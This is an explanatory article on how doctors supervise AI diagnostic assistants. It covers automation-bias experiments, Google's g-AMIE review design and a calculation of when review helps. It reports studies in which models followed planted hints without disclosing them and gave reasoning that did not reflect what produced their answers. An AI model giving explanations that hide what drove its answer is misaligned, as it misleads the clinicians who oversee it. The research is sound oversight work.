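# Human supervision of AI diagnostic assistants that act for patients

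## Who does what when an AI assists with a diagnosis

An AI diagnostic assistant is software that gathers a patient's information and proposes a diagnosis or next steps to the patient, the clinician or both. Most recent ones run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and responds to text with text. When a health service uses one, a doctor or nurse normally supervises it. This is called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's actions or can stop them. How much that person can check depends on what they know, how much time they have and what the software shows them.

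### An invented case

A 24-year-old woman comes to a rural clinic with a tremor in her hands, slurred speech and several months of low mood. A nurse types her answers into the clinic's assistant, along with some old blood results that include mildly abnormal liver tests. The assistant puts Wilson's disease at the top of its differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. This is a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. The assistant also drafts a management plan, which sets out the proposed tests, treatment, referral and follow-up. The plan includes penicillamine, a drug that binds copper so the body can get rid of it but can harm the kidneys and bone marrow. The clinic's only doctor last read about Wilson's disease at medical school and has never prescribed the drug. The nearest liver specialist is a day's drive away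 and takes about three weeks to answer a letter.

The doctor is the local clinician, who is with the patient and is supposed to supervise the assistant. The nurse is an intermediary, since the assistant has only the information she typed. The liver specialist, if they replied, would be a remote specialist, advising on a patient they had not examined. The developer and the health provider never meet the patient. The developer built the assistant and chose what appears on the doctor's screen. The health provider runs the clinic, bought the assistant, and decides how many patients the doctor sees in a morning.

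Such shortages are common in rich countries too. In The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, the founder of an AI-doctor company says that half of US counties have no practising cardiologist.

### Acting on the patient's behalf

When people say that such software "acts for" a patient, they can mean quite different things. Sometimes they mean only that it advises her. The Spokesman-Review reported that Morgan Gleason, a 27-year-old American with an autoimmune disorder, uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested a different illness from the one her doctors had diagnosed, and the new assessment got her into a clinical trial. No clinician reviewed the advice before she received it.

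An assistant can also speak for the patient to clinicians. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews a patient by text and then writes up the case for a doctor. If the write-up omits something, it can mislead even a doctor who reasons well.

An assistant can also take steps itself, such as ordering a test or issuing a prescription. In a Utah pilot, a chatbot refills prescriptions. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, treat the line between recommending and executing as critical, and want explicit human approval before software takes any high-impact action. In the rural clinic, the assistant speaks for the woman to the doctor. If it were connected to the pharmacy's ordering system, it could also start her on penicillamine.

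### What there is to check

The facts are the easiest part for the doctor to check. The doctor can ask the woman again when the tremor began, look at the original blood results, and compare both with what the nurse entered. None of this requires knowledge of Wilson's disease. To support such checks, Vedadi and colleagues put the full interview transcript next to the assistant's summary. But if nobody asked whether a brother or sister had liver trouble, a non-specialist reading the transcript may not notice the gap. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), which uses newborn discharge as its test case, argues that telling clinicians to "check" the AI may be inadequate when the knowledge they would need is scattered among several people.

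Checking the reasoning means asking why the assistant proposed Wilson's disease from these facts and not thyroid disease, alcohol or a medicine's side effect. Checking the result means comparing the proposal with later evidence from a urine copper test, an eye examination for the brownish rings that copper can leave in the cornea, and her condition in six months.

A correct diagnosis does not show that the reasoning was sound. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, and that a checklist can verify only what the text contains. This matters little to this woman if her diagnosis is right, but the same shortcut may give the next patient with a tremor the wrong answer.

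### Why the reasoning is so hard to check

The doctor lacks specialist knowledge of both the disease and the software. Understanding the software means knowing how the developer trained it, where it is known to fail, and how this patient compares with the people in the training data. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) argues that no amount of clinical experience supplies this knowledge.

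Even experts need evidence they can examine to resolve a disagreement with an AI. Hanhart and Zohar draw on fieldwork by Lebovitz and colleagues in three radiology departments of a teaching hospital, where AI readings regularly differed from the radiologists' own. Radiologists in only one department worked through the disagreement. They were reading chest CT scans, and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and pull up older scans. Colleagues elsewhere who were reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing more to examine, and radiologists in the other two departments either accepted the software's output or ignored it. The doctor in the rural clinic has only a few blood results and a paragraph of explanation to examine.

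The reasons an AI assistant shows on the screen may not be what produced its answer. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps leading to a conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such an account faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They argue that current models often fail this test and that researchers take too little notice. Of the 35 medical papers in their sample, 14 based central claims on treating the chain of thought as a true account of how the model works.

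Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required each model to tie every reasoning step to a passage of the question. When they blanked out those passages one at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. When they instead added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models picked that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, but Claude's did about half the time. A mistaken diagnosis in an old referral note might have a similar effect, though the study tested only explicit hints.

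Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed its answer in 23.3% of cases, and in 19.2% when the concept was a symptom. Oddly, the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right than when it was wrong (scores of 0.212 and 0.398).

These removal tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A well-made exam question contains several clues that point to the same answer, and a good doctor who lost one would often still give that answer. This would also help explain the odd result about right answers, since easy questions contain more clues than the model needs, while a model that is having difficulty changes its answer after very small edits. Bolla and colleagues say that their test measures how sensitive the output is and does not show what happens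 inside the model.

The audit by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, partly avoids this problem because it also checks whether the written reasoning reflects the change. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the model Llama-3.1-8B still explained how to treat the acute form and gave the same drug. Among such cases where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9%. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the old answer was therefore usually acceptable, but an explanation that still describes the original patient is much harder to excuse.

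All of these results come from exam questions, and most of the models in the audit were small or old, so 10% and 73% should not be read as failure rates for a product in a clinic. The findings do support the narrower conclusion that a doctor who reads a sensible explanation and agrees with it has not thereby checked how the assistant got its answer. The explanation still has some use, and Barez and colleagues recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. For example, if it cites a low level of a blood protein, the doctor can check whether anyone measured it.

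Clinicians also have limited time to supervise AI. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026) notes that they make hundreds of decisions a day and cannot constantly monitor every output. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study in which doctors spent 49.2% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. According to the review, it is unclear whether AI reduces the mental load or just shifts it from writing to verifying. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small trial of AI-drafted reports on chronic illness in which doctors felt obliged to review every report in full because they would be accountable for any harm. Only one minor concern arose in 24 cases, but the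 full reviews reduced the hoped-for time savings.

Finally, nobody knows the right answer when the doctor has to decide. Copper tests take days or weeks at a clinic like this one, and the results can be borderline. Treatment may not settle the matter quickly either, because penicillamine initially worsens tremor and speech in some Wilson's patients. If the woman gets worse in the second week, the diagnosis may be wrong, or it may be right and the drug may be having this known effect. Even the answers that developers use for training and testing are somewhat uncertain. Hanhart and Zohar point out that the labels on diagnostic images are expert judgements and reflect the experts' disagreements.

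### The specialist's letter

Doctors often act on advice they cannot check. Suppose the liver specialist had examined the woman and written to the doctor recommending penicillamine. The doctor would be no better able to reconstruct the specialist's reasoning than the AI's, and would probably prescribe the drug.

A doctor's trust in a specialist rests on several things. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) takes four of them from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: long training, state and board certification, oversight by peers, and professional codes. The doctor may also know the specialist's track record from earlier patients, and can call the specialist with questions. In Britain, the medical regulator's guidance, the GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, requires a doctor who recommends a drug to consider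 whether the colleague can prescribe it safely, and says the recommending doctor should be willing to answer questions. For a new or rarely prescribed drug, the specialist should specify the dose and agree a protocol for treatment.

The GMC guidance also requires the prescriber to be satisfied that the prescription is needed, appropriate and within their competence. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, tells its members that whoever signs the prescription is accountable for it, even when a specialist recommended it. The BMA's *Prescribing in general practice* (2025) describes prescribing shared with a specialist as voluntary work that a general practice may decline for any reason, including lack of competence. In the rural clinic, a refusal would leave the woman with no prescriber.

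Some scholars think the contrast between AI assistants and human experts is overstated. Hanhart and Zohar discuss Bearman and Ajjawi, who observe that human expertise is about as hard to trace as the workings of an algorithm and conclude that clinicians should learn to work with opacity. The philosopher Alex London, whom Theunissen and Browning quote, holds that careful testing of whether a tool works matters more than an explanation of how it works. An assistant may even have a better documented track record than a specialist, since a developer can test it on thousands of cases and few specialists have comparable figures.

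Hanhart and Zohar reply that a score across a population establishes nothing certain about this patient. That is true, but the same limit applies to a specialist's record, which also comes from other patients. Their stronger point is that a model's mistakes fall on the same groups of patients in every hospital that runs it, while a radiologist's mistakes are mostly not shared by other radiologists. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of American hospitals, which missed 67% of septic patients in an outside test.

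They also say that a clinician cannot question an algorithm. This is clearly true of software that reads images. A chat assistant replies when the doctor types "why not thyroid disease?", but the reply is more text from the same model, so its faithfulness is equally in doubt. The specialist can re-examine the woman or admit to having been unsure, and can lose their licence, whereas the assistant has no licence to lose. Responsibility stays with the clinician, though the courts may decide that the developer shares it.

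### Forms of supervision

If the doctor cannot follow the reasoning, a lot depends on when the doctor gets to step in.

Under review before release, a clinician approves each output before it reaches the patient or takes effect. Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE this way. During the interview, the software must not give "individualized medical advice", which they define as a diagnosis or a management recommendation fitted to the particular patient. A second program checks every reply for such advice. The doctor later reads the case and either edits the draft and sends it or asks to follow up with the patient directly. This review can stop a wrong prescription before anyone dispenses it, if the doctor recognises the error and resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own judgement or the evidence. The review cannot help with anything urgent that comes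 up in the interview, such as a patient typing that she has thought about suicide, because no clinician knows until the doctor opens the file.

Live supervision closes that gap, because a clinician watches the exchange as it happens and can stop it. The clinician can also ask the question about brothers and sisters while the woman is still there to answer. But this occupies a clinician for the whole of every conversation, which Vedadi and colleagues set out to avoid, and a clinician who has never seen Wilson's disease won't know more about it from watching.

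Review after the fact means checking all or a sample of the outputs that have already taken effect. It comes too late to keep the first patient from taking the wrong drug, though it may catch the error before she has taken much of it, and the reviewer may have the copper results by then. A reviewer who reads cases from many clinics can also see patterns that no single doctor could, such as an assistant that proposes penicillamine far too often. Dinc and Ardic suggest tracking how often clinicians override the software and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Smaller samples miss more errors. A provider that reviews one prescription in twenty, picked at random, will miss any particular bad one 95% of the time.

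## Experiments in which doctors were given wrong AI advice

Every form of supervision depends on someone noticing when the assistant is wrong. It is hard to measure how often doctors do so in a working clinic, where the correct diagnosis may not be known for months. In an experiment, researchers can insert errors deliberately and count how often doctors catch them.

### A trial in Pakistan

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a plan to measure how much doctors rely on ChatGPT when it is wrong. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically, so they were probably better prepared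 than most doctors who use such software at work.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and could choose to open ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 of the doctors and, for the other 22, put deliberate errors into those for three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor belonged to. They gave credit for the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

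Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it must have got only about 62% of the altered cases right to average 76.1% overall. On that rough estimate, the doctors lost nearly three correct diagnoses in ten to wrong advice. The loss was presumably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

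The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It was also small, and the patients were fictitious. The doctors could not ask patients follow-up questions, which is often how a doctor finds out that a diagnosis does not fit.

The error rate was also unrealistic, because the assistant was wrong half the time. A doctor who sees three mistakes in 75 minutes may well become suspicious, while one who sees a mistake every few weeks may have stopped looking, so the trial could understate the problem. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than in a test of the software, because the researchers wrote the errors and were studying the doctors.

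### Automation bias before chatbots

Doctors accepted wrong advice from machines long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians could check the trace themselves, a common skill among doctors, which may explain why they rejected most of the wrong readings.

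Radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when AI advice was wrong in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

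Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than half of the most experienced readers' ratings were wrong too. These were specialists working in their own field with the whole image in front of them, and the doctor in the rural clinic has neither advantage. However, the choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be a matter of judgement. A radiologist who is undecided between two of them may reasonably let a second opinion settle it, which is a less serious error than overlooking a tumour.

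A study in PLOS Digital Health suggests that doctors may not notice wrong AI advice even after seeing how patients respond to treatment. According to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues showed doctors a fictitious disease, a treatment, and an AI system that classed patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to that treatment. The classes were meaningless because the treatment worked moderately well in both, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to notice that patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. They did no better than the lay people in an earlier study by the same team.

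Viñas and colleagues accept that the effect may be weaker in real practice, especially in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. But if the woman with the tremor improves slightly on penicillamine, a doctor who expects improvement may still take that as proof of Wilson's disease.

Some evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assists patients before they see a specialist. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessment. However, the classifier would also do poorly if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors. The trial is good evidence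 against wholesale copying, but it did not test how doctors respond when the chatbot makes a serious mistake.

### Do explanations help?

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues used a systematically biased model to test whether showing clinicians the software's reasons helps them notice its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, it was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

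Highlighting parts of the image has not worked much better in later research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that most influenced the model raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Surgeons using such a map still have to work out why those regions affected the prediction.

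Written reasons have worked better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, given as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

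Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five were 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, which was not a significant difference, even though doctors are trained to think in such lists. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank to 4.6 points but remained significant.

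Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists find and correct the model's errors. It could do that by sending them back to the scan, even if it was not how GPT-4 reached its answer. Two other things could explain at least some of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had slightly better advice. A persuasive explanation will also raise average accuracy whenever the model is usually right, because doctors follow its advice more often. That persuasiveness would do harm when the model is wrong, which is when the health provider most needs the supervisor it is paying for.

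### Warnings, and making up one's mind first

Qazi's group then tested an on-screen warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

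This is an encouraging result for an inexpensive measure, although the design cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. A bigger worry is that the researchers inserted the errors, so the three rating models had no special reason to make the same ones. If ChatGPT itself mistakes a rare disease for a common one because the common one dominates medical writing, other models trained on much the same writing may make the same mistake, and the light will stay green. A traffic light might therefore work worst for diseases like Wilson's, where the local doctor most needs it.

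In another approach, the doctor commits to a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order, including one in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. One definite advantage is that it leaves a record of the doctor's first diagnosis, so a health provider can see how often the advice corrected a doctor who was wrong and how often it misled one who was right.

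It is less clear whether this order also makes doctors more accurate. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors who used an assistant while they were reasoning with doctors who saw its input afterwards, and accuracy rose substantially in both arrangements. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues even found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. But average accuracy is the wrong test here, because thinking first could protect a doctor from the occasional terrible suggestion and still lower the average if it also made the doctor reluctant to accept good suggestions.

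In the rural clinic, thinking first would be of limited help. A doctor who has not considered Wilson's disease will write down another diagnosis, see the assistant's suggestion, and have no better grounds than before for choosing between them. In the *Co-reasoning* study, five junior specialists differed widely in accuracy when they worked alone, but with the assistant's help on rare diseases they all scored between 46.67% and 50%. The study presents this as the assistant improving the weaker doctors' accuracy, but the same pattern would be expected if all five had mostly adopted the assistant's answers.

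### Does the pair beat the better partner?

Most studies compare how well doctors do with and without AI. A health provider deciding whether to pay for a doctor to supervise the AI also needs to know whether the two together do better than the AI alone.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Physicians with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

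Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians generally performed better with AI, but the pair beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by the hospital physician Rajiva Gupta, reports figures apparently from the same analysis. It says clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which pairs on average did not outperform the AI alone.

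Studies outside medicine have had similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers from all fields on people working with generative AI, and to combine their results. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs gained more when the AI gave explanations, and also when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in further experiments, since studies that include explanations may differ in other ways. They checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

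Doctors can do worse than a good AI assistant by ignoring its correct advice as well as by trusting its wrong advice. In the randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who had an AI assistant for written consultations improved modestly but still did worse than leading models alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and physicians left many of the appropriate recommendations in the transcripts out of their answers. If they had included every recommendation the assistant gave them, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. *RareLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in rare diseases, where the model helped physicians a great deal but they still did not perform as well as the model.

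Doctors and AI have real potential as a team because people and software tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which humans often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed. Adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians, or one human to a group of models, substantially improved the combined answer. But pooling separate opinions is quite different from asking one doctor to approve or reject a single answer, and a clinic with only one doctor has no group of doctors whose opinions it can pool.

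### When review makes things worse

A simple calculation shows how a careful reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right with probability p. The reviewer sometimes spoils a right answer, with probability f, and sometimes corrects a wrong one, with probability c. The share of final answers that are right is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If an assistant is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, a reviewer who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong ones will introduce 45 errors and correct 30. Review then lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

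Review helps only if the reviewer rescues more patients than they spoil, which means that c must be greater than pf/(1 − p). Here that is 0.45. The same reviewer would be very useful with a weaker assistant:

| Assistant right (p) | Spoiled per 1,000 | Corrected per 1,000 | Right after review | Review helps if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 35 | 90 | 0.755 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 30 | 0.885 | 0.45 |
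| 0.95 | 47.5 | 15 | 0.9175 | 0.95 |

As the assistant becomes more accurate, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so wrongly changing a small share of the right answers can cancel out the benefit of correcting a large share of the wrong ones. At 95%, a reviewer who wrongly changes one right answer in twenty would have to correct nearly every mistake to break even. A reviewer who made last year's results more accurate may therefore make this year's less accurate, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

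The wrong-advice experiments give rough estimates of the real f and c. The doctors in Pakistan missed the diagnosis in 9.5% of cases even with sound advice, and by the earlier estimate they got about 62% right when the advice was wrong. At those rates, review would improve an assistant that is right less than about 87% of the time and would make a more accurate one worse. The break-even point is about 72% for Dratsch's very experienced radiologists and about 49% for the inexperienced ones. These figures are crude because some of the Pakistani doctors never opened the advice, so they could neither spoil nor correct it. Both experiments also used far more errors than a clinic would see, and reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare.

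The two rates also tend to move together. A warning that makes doctors more suspicious should raise c, but it may also raise f if they start to reject good advice. An average score alone cannot separate the two effects, and it would change with the assistant's accuracy.

The rates may also change over the years. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot detect a gradual loss of skill, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. If doctors who let an assistant propose every diagnosis get worse at making their own, c will fall while better software raises the value c needs to reach. The rural doctor has hardly any skill to lose in diagnosing Wilson's disease. But a doctor who reads good reasoning every day may learn from it and improve.

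In the model, the reviewer can only keep or replace an answer, whereas a real doctor can also order a urine copper test, phone the specialist or wait a week. The model doesn't count the doctor's time. It also assumes that someone knows p for this clinic's patients, but the developer may have measured it on quite different people.

Above all, it counts every error as equally bad. In the example with 45 spoiled answers and 30 corrected ones, review does more good than harm if the corrected errors are on average more than one and a half times as serious as the spoiled answers. They could easily be. The 45 patients might each wait another week for the right treatment, while the 30 might have taken a toxic drug for a disease they did not have. But the spoiled answers could also be the more serious ones. A cautious doctor who has never prescribed penicillamine may strike it out, and if the woman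 does have Wilson's disease, copper will keep building up in her liver and brain.

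## Google's simulated consultations with a doctor reviewing afterwards

The wrong-advice experiments used errors that researchers had planted. In 2025, Google researchers came closer to ordinary practice by having experienced doctors review whatever a working assistant produced. The assistant was g-AMIE, an interviewing system that Vedadi and colleagues designed so that a doctor reviews its output before release. It is a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, and the "g" stands for the guardrail that bars it from giving patients individual advice.

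Vedadi and colleagues contrast g-AMIE with Mo, a chat assistant on the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo within 15 minutes and can stop the conversation to take over. With g-AMIE, a doctor reviews the cases after the consultations have finished.

### From interview to draft message

In one published example, an actor played Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. g-AMIE interviewed her by text in three phases. In the first, the system asks about the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits, and updates a summary of the case before each new question. This phase ends when the system has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a turn limit. In the second, it asks questions that could help distinguish between the competing diagnoses. In the third, it presents a summary, asks whether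 anything is missing, takes the patient's questions and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.

Amy didn't mention that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding in the stomach, until the third phase, when g-AMIE asked if it had missed anything. A clinician in one of the comparison groups, interviewing the same fictional patient, asked directly about blood and also learned that she had passed black, tarry stools.

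The second program, the guardrail, checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply. Vedadi and colleagues developed it using 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, which three medical students had labelled. The program agreed with the final labels about 96% of the time, but this figure is favourable to the program because the researchers took those labels from the two students who agreed with each other most. All three students agreed only 80% of the time, so it is often unclear what counts as individual advice.

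When Amy asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case. It said her coffee-ground vomit was important, but ended the conversation by telling her that instructions would come by email. A doctor on the telephone might have told her to go to hospital that day. The guardrail's definition of advice includes referrals and "other interventions", so g-AMIE would arguably have broken the rule by telling her to go.

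After the interview, a third program writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured (objective), the assessment and the plan. The program writes the first two parts, then uses them and the transcript to produce the differential diagnosis and management plan. Finally, it turns the results into a plain-language message to the patient. An early mistake can therefore affect the later steps. In one case, the note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and the program then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely in its assessment.

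### The review screen

The reviewing doctor sees all this on a single screen, which Google calls the clinician cockpit. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then sends the patient either the draft message or a fixed message asking for another consultation.

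Ten outpatient doctors helped design the screen. The researchers asked them to imagine the AI as a junior doctor checking in by text before finishing a visit. All ten wanted access to the transcript. They expected it to show which symptoms the patient had confirmed or denied, to help them think of further questions, and to let them follow the AI's reasoning.

The transcript serves the first two purposes well but is much less useful for following the reasoning, because it contains only the conversation. The screen does not show the running list of possible diagnoses that g-AMIE keeps while interviewing a patient and that guides its questions. The note includes a justification for the final differential diagnosis, but like other explanations from language models, it may not describe what produced the answer.

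### How the researchers tested it

Vedadi and colleagues adapted a common medical school exam in which actors play patients from a script. A specialist laboratory wrote 60 scenarios, each with a correct diagnosis, recommended next steps and a list of warning signs to ask about. Only half the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants, who train for less time than doctors, to diagnose or manage on their own.

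Actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of a group of ten physician assistants and ten nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message afterwards.

Another 20 primary care doctors then reviewed the cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience and had all supervised other clinicians. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient, but not who had taken the history. Some may have guessed, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the others. 19 more doctors rated the interviews, the drafts, the edits and the reviewers' decisions.

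### g-AMIE against the clinicians

| Share of 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
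| Overall result poor or very poor | 20% | 25% | 35% |

g-AMIE was clearly better at diagnosis. One of Google's own Gemini models marked the first diagnoses against the scenario's answer, which might seem to favour a system built on Gemini, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's differential diagnoses. It asked about 64.2% of the listed warning signs, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the comparison groups. Management plans were weak everywhere. By the automated marking, g-AMIE's covered only 38.5% of the recommended steps, and the clinicians' covered even fewer.

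The 90.0% figure for keeping to the ban is based on one rater's opinion of each conversation, and the students had already shown how much such opinions differ. Raters found no g-AMIE conversation that definitely contained advice, compared with 15% of the early-career doctors' and 5% of the other clinicians'. The doctors' failures are understandable, since doctors are taught as students to link their questions to possible diagnoses and don't ordinarily withhold those diagnoses from patients. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that she needed blood tests to adjust her medication, as a doctor normally would. The ban may also have interfered with the doctors' thinking, so 53.3% probably understates how well they diagnose in their own clinics.

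Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken different doctors in an earlier Google study. Typing is slow, so the saving over a spoken appointment could be much smaller. The 40% figure also doesn't seem to include the further consultations that reviewers requested for 6.7% of g-AMIE's patients. If each took as long as a full text consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

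### What the reviewers changed

The doctor who reviewed Amy's consultation made one very useful edit. The draft message already recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera. The doctor added that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned, or if she had bleeding, severe pain or fever.

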